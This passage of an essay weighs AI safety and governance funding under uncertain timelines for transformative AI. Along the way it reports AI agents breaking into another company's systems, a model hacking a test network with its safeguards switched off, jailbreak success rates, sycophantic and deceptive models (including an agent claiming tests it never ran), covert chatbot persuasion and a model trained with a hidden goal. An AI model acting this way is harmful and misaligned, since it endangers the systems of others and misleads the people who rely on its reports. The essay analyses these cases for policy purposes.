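| 8% (central estimate for "never") | 0% | 7% |
| 14% (high estimate for "never") | 0% | 12% |
| 20% (not by 2100) | 0% | 17% |
| 45% (not by 2050) | 0% | 40% |

These shares describe how all funders together should divide their money. If others already spend 98% of the money on A, an extra dollar does more than four times as much good in C, so a small donor who accepts these numbers should give only to C.

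### Large stakes and small chances

Some people think the stakes determine how to divide effort, whatever the exact probabilities. Transformative AI could cause human extinction or leave people permanently without control of their future. Suppose A is therefore worth 1,000 times as much if AI arrives as C is if it doesn't. A is then the better bet unless the chance of "never" exceeds 99.9%, so even a very confident sceptic should fund it. Williams makes the milder claim that, because none of the sceptical arguments is conclusive, sceptics must allow that they may be wrong, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

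The usual objection that tiny chances of vast stakes should not rule decisions is hard to turn into a consistent rule. Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* shows that every theory of risky choices has at least one of three unappealing features. It may be reckless, trading a certain good of any size for a minute chance of something enormous. It may be timid, refusing an unlimited gain to avoid a minute extra risk. Or it may allow one option to beat a second, and the second to beat a third, without the first beating the third. Francis's *Summary: A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* gives borrowing from a loan shark because a lottery ticket might win tomorrow as an everyday example of recklessness, and running out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops as one of timidity.

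In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero, which was roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the day. Under that rule, the objection would apply to arrival itself only if "never" were more than 99.99% likely. If the probability of "never" is below 56%, A beats C on the values in the table without any appeal to vast stakes. Between 56% and 99.9%, stakes of up to 1,000 to 1 can tip the decision. The estimates of 3.5 to 14% for "never" are far below all these thresholds, and the 45% estimate for no arrival by 2050 is also below them.

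The objection has more force against a single gift. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* gives a guess of about 1.5 in a million for the chance that $1 million given to AI safety prevents an AI takeover. Buffon would have ignored a chance that small. But if the guess is right and the effects of gifts simply add up, the $1.6 billion that the post estimates will be given in 2026 has about a 1 in 400 chance of preventing a takeover. If every donor ignored the small effect of their own gift, this larger combined effect would be lost, so it makes more sense to apply the rule of ignoring tiny probabilities to the field as a whole. According to a forum summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen also argues that ignoring tiny probabilities does not defeat the case for protecting the distant future.

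A ratio of 1,000 to 1 is much harder to defend than the chance of arrival. A world without transformative AI would still face catastrophes. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gave AI about a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, which is only three times his figure for engineered pandemics. Large stakes also matter only as far as the work can change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues warn that the argument can be used to justify almost any amount of precaution, while the harms of too much are easy to miss. For example, badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued.

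### Why early arrival comes first

If transformative AI arrives in 2030, only people working now can prepare for it. If it arrives in 2070, others will have decades to do the work, with a better idea of what is coming. Cotton-Barratt compared the value of one more unit of work on AGI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with the value of one more unit on AGI arriving in the 50 years after that ("later"):

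value of soon ÷ value of later = (p_soon/p_later) × (n_soon/n_later) × (r_later/r_soon)

Here p is the probability of arrival in each period, n is how well people can aim their work today, and r is the total work each problem will receive before it needs a solution. The median guesses of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these guesses, an extra hour spent on early arrival was worth about three times as much as one spent on later arrival, even though the researchers thought early arrival much less likely.

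That result depended heavily on whose guesses were used. Only five people estimated the last ratio, and their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30. With 1.4, the result is 0.46, which makes work on later arrival about twice as valuable as work on earlier arrival.

Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which work attracts more work, as when a new research field trains its own students. This model multiplies 0.22 by 3, the median guess of how much more work the later problem had already received. The result is 0.66, which makes work on later arrival about one and a half times as valuable as work on earlier arrival. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models.

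The central estimates given earlier are a 55% chance of arrival by 2050 and a 25% chance between 2050 and 2100. The ratio of these probabilities is about 2.2, ten times what it was in 2015. If nothing else had changed, work on early arrival would clearly be the better use of effort in both models. But attention has also moved towards early arrival. If early arrival has now received three times as much work as later arrival, the growth model gives 2.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.7, so work on later arrival is again slightly better.

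Cotton-Barratt left out futures without AGI because present work probably matters less in them. Most work for those futures can also wait. A foundation that will want to fund programme C in 2050 can invest the money today and, at 3% a year after inflation, have twice as much by then.

### What late arrival favours

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) argues for patience. A distant threat is hard to see, so research on it may address the wrong danger or duplicate work that others would have done anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research at that time had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. Recruiting people, learning skills and correcting a wrong course could be worth ten times as much if done early, because their benefits build up. Some direct research also has to start early because each of its many stages depends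 on the one before.

Ord advised concentrating on this groundwork for about a decade and doing more of the research on particular risks afterwards. That decade is over, so it is time for that research even on his slower schedule.

*Broad Timelines* (Ord, March 2026) gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. With dates this uncertain, slow projects are worth more than people in a hurry tend to think. A book takes about five years from first plan to real influence. Ord sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. The same reasoning applies to founding an organisation or training students, although direct safety work may be worth more now, while few people do it.

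Late arrival also favours plans that don't depend on today's circumstances. By 2035 the United States will have a different president, other companies may lead AI development, and China may have a much stronger chip industry. Ord concludes that people who take late arrival seriously should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever currently holds power.

Ord thinks governments and universities prepare too little for early arrival, while specialists in AI safety may prepare too little for late arrival. A commenter on the forum copy of *Broad Timelines* disagrees about the specialists, expecting work for early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, and thinking that work for late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. Work on methods of testing AI does seem likely to remain useful, unlike a campaign to influence one particular administration. Forethought's *Short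 Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing each scenario by its probability and by how much a given strategy would achieve in it, and argues that the usual case for focusing on early arrival overlooks important counterarguments.

### What waiting is worth

Option value is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a foundation must put its whole budget into either A or C, and the chance of "never" is 10%. Choosing A today is worth 9. Suppose the foundation could instead wait five years and learn for certain whether transformative AI would ever arrive. If there is a 20% chance that AI arrives during the wait, when A would come too late, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × 8, or 7.8, which is less than choosing A today.

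If the chance of no arrival were 45%, choosing A today would be worth 5.5 and waiting 7.1, so waiting would be better if it revealed the answer. It almost certainly wouldn't, because five quiet years could mean either a permanent ceiling or a pause. Ord also expects the uncertainty to last until the events are upon us. A better way to preserve options is to start now with resources that can be used for other purposes, such as savings, political influence and general skills. For example, a statistician who tests AI models can later test medicines, and a security engineer who protects an AI laboratory can later protect a hospital.

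### Losing money and credibility together

A stall in AI progress would make programme C more important but could empty the fund that pays for it. Much of the money for AI safety comes from people whose wealth depends on AI companies. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, began with a fortune made at Facebook, and that its founders were early investors in Anthropic.

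*Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* attributes about $1.2 billion of the $1.6 billion in 2026 AI safety spending to Coefficient Giving. The $1.2 billion figure is probably too high. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, and about half goes to global health, which leaves about $1 billion for everything else.

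Much larger sums may come from Anthropic's shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values the commitments of the company and its employees at about $144 billion on 23 November, when a share cost $87.64. Each $1 change in the share price changes that value by about $1.6 billion. By 4 December the shares were about 45% above their $83 offer price (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, 2026), so the same commitments were worth nearly $200 billion. Only part of this will go to AI safety, and many employees cannot sell most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders have pledged another $112 billion, valued at the offer price, but they are not legally bound to give it.

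The money pays for scrutiny that companies might not apply to themselves. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood Research, a non-profit with a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving, was one of the two outside organisations that investigated. TNW points out that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for this work.

In *AI stocks could crash*, Todd (2024) used option prices to estimate that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had about a 15% chance of losing more than half their value within a year. Todd expected a crash to reduce donations and make people who had warned about AI look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble. A crash would also make new laws harder to pass, and low morale could make these problems worse.

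If AI shares fall because progress has stalled, the danger is probably further away, so safety work needs less money for a while. Some donors therefore hold AI shares, which pay most when safety work is most urgent. This strategy is called *mission hedging*.

Mission hedging with AI shares suits programme A but is the wrong strategy for programme C, which becomes useful if AI stalls. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion, all in AI shares, and intends to spend $920 million on A and $80 million on C. If AI stalls and the shares lose three quarters of their value, as the Nasdaq did after 2000, C would have only $20 million left. Keeping C's $80 million in government bonds would prevent this at little cost to A. Programme A also needs a few years' running costs in safe assets, because shares can crash while AI keeps improving.

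Donors disagree about how far to diversify beyond that. *Most Anthropic equity*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues for moving charitable money out of Anthropic and into investments that pay off when AI safety donors are poorer. If Anthropic's shares do well, those donors will be rich and an extra dollar will matter less. Some readers of Todd's post want donors to sell all their AI shares, since owning them gives people a reason to play down the risks. Todd shares the concern, but replied that if AI companies grew from 5% to half of the stock market, donors without AI shares would miss most of the gains in the future they worry about.

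AI safety has lost a major funder before. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concluded that funders should probably spend more immediately, and named the FTX Foundation as one of the funders with a crucial role. The cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022, and some of the foundation's grants were later clawed back. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes the view that gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares would not face clawbacks even if the whole industry failed. In that case, organisations could keep what they had already received but would still lose the donations they were expecting.

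Stating forecasts as probabilities protects credibility better than naming a year. Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, who considers 2028 the most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that it arrives by the end of that year, with a median of 2030 and a 10% chance that it takes more than about 25 years. Many people took the scenario's title as a firm prediction, and Ord expects some of them to call it discredited when 2027 passes. "About one chance in four by the end of 2028" is harder to turn into a headline, but it would not be refuted if such AI had not arrived by then.

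### Sunset clauses and capability triggers

Laws can allow for uncertainty too. A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. An expensive licensing system with such a clause would end by default if transformative AI never arrived.

In the United States, expiry dates on laws have gone wrong in two ways. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The 1994 ban on assault weapons expired after ten years because Congress failed to renew it, although many people still wanted it.

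An AI law could also expire during a lull. On the earlier central estimates, if transformative AI has not arrived by 2050, it still has about a 56% chance of arriving by 2100 (25 divided by 45). A sensible expiry clause would let the costly duties lapse and keep cheap ones, such as reporting the largest training runs.

A *capability trigger* is a rule that takes effect only when AI can do some particular thing. If AI stalls, the rule never applies and imposes almost no burden. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect late arrival should reconsider when AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research. They would tie security rules to what AI can do, and support for workers to what happens in the economy.

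The main objection is that a trigger may fire too late. If a safeguard takes two years to set up and the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, that length will grow 64-fold before the safeguard is ready. To be prepared for AI that can do a year's work (about 2,000 hours) alone, a government would then have to set the trigger at tasks of about 31 hours.

That trigger is about to be met if we use METR's benchmark estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models, but it is more than two years away if we use OpenAI's internal figure of 12 minutes. A law that did not specify the measurement would lead to a dispute over whether the trigger had been met, instead of putting the safeguard into effect. Companies also use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so inspectors who test only public products will learn late that a model has met the trigger.

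Sarma and colleagues also advise against automatic "trip wires". AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, and policy hardly changed. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. But leaving everything to later judgement makes it easy for governments to ignore the next milestone too.

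A compromise would be to make the less burdensome steps automatic and leave the more burdensome ones to a decision with a deadline. At 31 hours, for instance, inspectors could get immediate access to a company's internal models, and the regulator would have to decide within 90 days whether to require more. The inspectors would have to be trained before the threshold is reached. Help for workers also has to be prepared in advance. A government can wait for job losses before it pays out more unemployment insurance, but it may need years to pass the laws and build the payment system.

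## Which safety and governance work pays off if transformative AI never arrives

If AI progress stopped today, the models of December 2026 would stay in use, and people would keep finding new uses for them. Some of these models can break into company networks, change people's minds more effectively than champion debaters, or keep lonely teenagers talking for hours. Much of the safety and governance work people now justify by the prospect of transformative AI would therefore be useful even if transformative AI never arrived.

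### What a stall would leave behind

The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, it contained no planted weakness for models to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took a little over five hours and cost $50. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

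The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. But many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy, and many small organisations have nobody watching at night.

Such attacks would keep getting cheaper even if AI stopped becoming more capable. If only chips improved, so that a dollar bought 1.5 times as much compute each year, the $168 attack would cost about $22 after five years. It would cost 16 cents if the cost fell fourfold each year, the rate estimated earlier for a fixed workload.

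Safeguards help for now. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried twenty times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, though real attempts are not independent and OpenAI sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. The larger problem is that some companies publish models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. Those models are months behind the best ones today, but they would catch up in a long stall.

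Persuasion looks less dangerous outside the laboratory than in it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for policies in text chats with members of the British public. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. Its advantage in the debates seems to have come from the amount of information it provided. AI wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters 54, and when the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

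Outside testers should check popular chatbots for covert political persuasion, because whoever controls one could attempt it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against some users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21. But people rarely seek out such conversations in ordinary life, and *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI's success in studies has carried over to real politics. Still, one point among 50 million users would be half a million people, and fewer than that can decide a close election.

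The evidence of harm from companion chatbots is more direct but harder to interpret. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that 14.7% of 3,466 American adolescents surveyed said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 47.1% reported at least one chatbot-related harm. These self-reports can't establish what the chatbots wrote or what effect it had. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers other surveys in which users described withdrawing socially and having false beliefs reinforced. Companion chatbots may also help some people, since *Tool or Companion?* mentions evidence that they reduce loneliness in the short term.

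### Ten kinds of work in three futures

Sarma and colleagues call an investment robust if it pays off whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through quite different methods. Their examples for governments include technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems. The ratings in the table are judgements about a stricter test, whether the work pays off if transformative AI never arrives. They cover three versions of that future: AI stops improving, AI improves but the economy adopts it too slowly to be transformed, or governments ban further development.

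| Work | Stall | Slow adoption | Ban | Worth doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting deception and sycophancy | High | High | High | In any case |
| Evaluation, incident reporting, outside assessors | High | High | High | In any case |
| Software security | High | High | High | In any case |
| Defence against engineered pandemics | High | High | High | In any case |
| Liability and consumer protection | High | High | High | In any case |
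| Support for displaced workers | Medium | High | Medium | In any case |
| Interpretability | Medium | Medium | Medium | In part |
| Tracking large-scale compute | Low | Low | High | In part |
| Treaties on superintelligence | Low | Low | High | Only if arrival is likely |
| Aligning systems far beyond human ability | Low | Medium | Low | Only if arrival is likely |

### Making present models honest

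Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The market alone will not remove it, because users like it. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* reports that people prefer and trust sycophantic replies, and that these replies make them less willing to take responsibility and repair their conflicts with others. Deception does more obvious damage at work, for example when a programming agent reports running a test it never ran.

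Developers can correct at least some harmful chatbot behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model praise almost anything users wrote. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that in 2025 Character.AI's chatbots encouraged users to starve and harm themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour after the company added safety measures, though one reporter's test is only weak evidence that such faults can be fixed.

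Fixing a fault in a model might be worth more if AI progress stalls than it is now. Today a company may replace the model within months and have to check the new one for the same fault, whereas in a stall people might use the corrected model for decades. If adoption is slow, honest models would help hospitals and banks decide which tasks they can safely hand over to AI. A ban on more capable AI would presumably leave present models legal, so their faults would still matter.

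### Testing, reporting and outside assessors

OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at behaving as people intend (alignment) and at staying within its permissions. But a company has an interest in a good result, so customers need outside assessors. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the tests, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor.

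Such results are useful even if transformative AI never arrives. On the day the Zero Energy results came out, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to reassess their risks, writing in its blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Under a ban, governments would need the same testers to work as inspectors.

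Aviation shows how much safety work can achieve after a product stops getting faster. Airliners fly at about the same speed as they did in the 1960s, but a passenger's risk of death per flight fell 39-fold, from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra. Better engines and navigation contributed, as did independent accident investigations and a confidential system, running since 1976, through which American pilots report their own mistakes. AI companies have less reason to be candid, because an incident report may end up in a lawsuit. A reporting law would therefore have to protect the people who report and penalise companies that conceal incidents.

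### Software and pandemics

After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Few organisations install fixes that quickly. British MPs warned in November that the country was unprepared for future cyber threats (Kelly, *Government slammed for 'complacent' cyber resilience stance*, 2026).

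This advice would be sound even if AI attacks proved less effective in practice, because human criminals exploit the same weaknesses. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 used a flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. It disrupted British hospitals and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. AI also helps defenders, since a model that can find a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel and draft the patches saves the kernel's maintainers work in all three futures.

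The case for pandemic defence hardly depends on AI. Marco Marani and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a pandemic with an impact like that of COVID-19 has about a 2% chance of starting in any year. The International Monetary Fund estimated that COVID-19 reduced world output by nearly $14 trillion up to 2024. These figures imply an average loss of about $280 billion a year, so measures that cut it by a tenth would be worth $28 billion a year, not counting lives saved. Monitoring sewage for new viruses, improving ventilation and stockpiling good masks would help against both natural and engineered diseases.

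AI adds to the danger mainly by helping people design pathogens. Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should respond once a model that can do this exists, without waiting for a company to sell it. Firms that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and this works whether the customer learned the design from a model or a textbook. Pandemic defence is also the only item in the table that directly reduces a leading risk of permanent collapse.

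### Courts and jobs

Chatbot companies have faced many lawsuits over harm, but no final judgment on whether they are responsible for it. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, found that no court had held one liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026. In the leading case, a mother sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties then settled, so these views were never tested at trial.

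State governments may get an answer from the courts. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Others want legislators to act first. *It's Time for Accountability* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) argues for a legal duty of care in place of voluntary commitments.

Courts are slow. The Florida case took two years from filing to dismissal, and chatbots changed greatly in that time. If AI progress stalled, a ruling about today's products would still fit the products on sale when it came. If adoption is slow, with clear rules a hospital would also know who pays when an AI system makes a mistake. But liability compensates victims only if the company can pay. Character.AI's bankruptcy filing in October 2026 is a good argument for compulsory insurance.

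Support for displaced workers would still matter if AI progress stalled, because employers have barely begun to use existing AI and job losses could continue for years as they adopt it. Ordinary unemployment insurance would also help people who lost their jobs in an AI stock crash, so a government needn't know which future to expect before improving it.

Retraining is a less certain investment. A 2012 evaluation for the US Department of Labor found that people in a programme for workers hurt by foreign trade were earning less after four years than similar workers outside it. Benjamin Hyman later compared applicants whose cases had been assigned, more or less at random, to lenient or strict officials, and found that those in the programme earned about $50,000 more over ten years. A government could reasonably start with income support and run trials of retraining. But a permanent income for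 a population whose labour nobody needs is worth its cost only if transformative AI arrives.

### Interpretability and compute tracking

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its most ambitious aim, detecting whether a system cleverer than its overseers is hiding its intentions, would be of little use if no such system ever existed. But interpretability is also useful for debugging quite simple AI. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had partly learned to recognise which hospital an image came from. Maps of what the network responded to included the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the image.

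Interpretability can also help with language models. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. Some of the successful teams relied heavily on the training data, so interpretability explains only part of their success.

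Ordinary testing is often cheaper than interpretability research, so a funder who expects AI progress to stall should support interpretability only where it finds faults that other tests miss. But a stall might also make interpretability research more productive, because researchers could study one model for decades instead of starting again with each new release.

Tracking large-scale compute is valuable mainly under a ban, when inspectors would have to know who owns the chips and what the chips are running. In a stall there would be few record-breaking training runs to find. Reporting rules can also fail to cover the models they are meant for. In 2023 a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less. A simple register of large data centres would still be a cheap way for a government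 to know who could run a hundred thousand hacking agents at once. Chips with built-in monitoring cost much more and make sense only for someone who expects either transformative AI or a ban.

### Treaties and superhuman systems

The value of a treaty against superintelligence depends on how likely transformative AI would be to arrive without it, and on whether a ban can last. The treaty would achieve nothing if no one could have built superintelligence anyway, but it may be the most valuable item in the table if it is the reason transformative AI never arrives.

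Some by-products of negotiation would be useful whether or not transformative AI arrives. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, and their leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to avoid misreading each other's fleet movements. A similar line for AI incidents would be useful now, since a government could mistake an attack by stray AI agents, such as OpenAI's, for an act of war.

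One part of the research on aligning systems far beyond human ability is also useful now, and would remain so even if models never improved. This is *scalable oversight*, the study of how to supervise work that people cannot fully check themselves, so that they can trust it. At 400 lines an hour, for example, one person would need about 31 working weeks to review the 500,000-line program that AI translated in under two weeks.

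Theoretical work on controlling an AI that can outwit all its overseers is much harder to justify if AI progress stalls. It would have some value if AI became superhuman but licensing, habits and bottlenecks kept the economy much as it is, because such an AI could still do great harm.

### Where opposite forecasts lead to the same advice

People who disagree sharply about the future have endorsed much of the first group. In 2025, three contributors to *AI 2027*, who expected AI to transform the world within a decade, wrote a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect gradual change. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* traces the idea to a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none.

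They all consider alignment unsolved and support research on interpretability and scalable oversight. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to keep present systems from controlling anything critical, such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They favour regular independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside researchers and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that rapid, secret AI progress would be dangerous.

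This agreement is impressive because it doesn't depend on a compromise about the forecasts. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that middle ground between the two views is hard to find. But five authors are a small group, and all already thought AI policy was important. Some of their shared forecasts also now look wrong. They expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by December 2026 it had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

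Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about how to handle AI that can match the best people at virtually everything. They think alignment helps but expect other forms of control to provide much of the protection. *AI 2027* agrees for weaker systems, but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, which makes alignment essential. Asterisk also reports a large disagreement over employment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

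### Resilience or restriction

The joint statement takes no position on open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Supporters of restrictions point out that a developer cannot recall a model once it is public, and that users can remove its safeguards. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, making society better able to withstand attacks and recover from them. They warn that restrictions concentrate AI in a few companies, where one failure can affect everyone. Sarma and colleagues also list barriers to open models and limits on defensive uses of AI among the downsides of preparing too hard for transformative AI to arrive early.

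Either side can be right, depending on who gets access while a model is restricted. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and open models catch up after eight months. If defenders with early access fix half of the remaining flaws every two months, about 60 are left when attackers get an equivalent model. If the restriction also shuts out hospitals and the volunteers who maintain free software, and fixing the first half takes eight months, 500 are left. Releasing the model immediately would expose all 1,000 to attackers on the first day. A short restriction with generous access for defenders looks better than immediate release or a long restriction that excludes most defenders.

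If AI progress stalled permanently, restriction would gradually become less useful as other developers caught up, and society would have to rely more on resilience. A ban would need tighter restrictions, because someone might make an existing open model much more capable through further training. Restriction is also easier to defend if transformative AI is near, since months of delay could then matter a great deal and society might not adapt in time. Part of the disagreement over open models is therefore about whether and when transformative AI will arrive.

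### Neglecting the work that matters most

One serious objection is that this way of choosing favours work nobody will regret over work that might matter most. The objection is correct if anyone uses the table to divide a budget. With the values in the earlier example and an 8% chance of "never", funding only the programme that helps equally in both futures would avoid the risk of wasting money but give up about a third of the expected value.

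The table is more useful for deciding who should pay for what. Even if they don't expect transformative AI, banks have reasons to fund software security, health ministries to fund pandemic defence, and consumer agencies to sue over harmful products. A foundation that does expect it can therefore often do more good by funding work that sceptics won't support, such as aligning superhuman systems.

Work from the first group would still help if transformative AI arrived, because experienced inspectors, secure data centres and a habit of reporting incidents would all make the transition safer. But if *AI 2027* is right that ordinary controls fail against superhuman systems, none of this would be enough. Alignment research may take many years, and it could be too late to start once everyone agrees that transformative AI is coming, so somebody has to fund it while there is still a real chance that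 it will never be needed.
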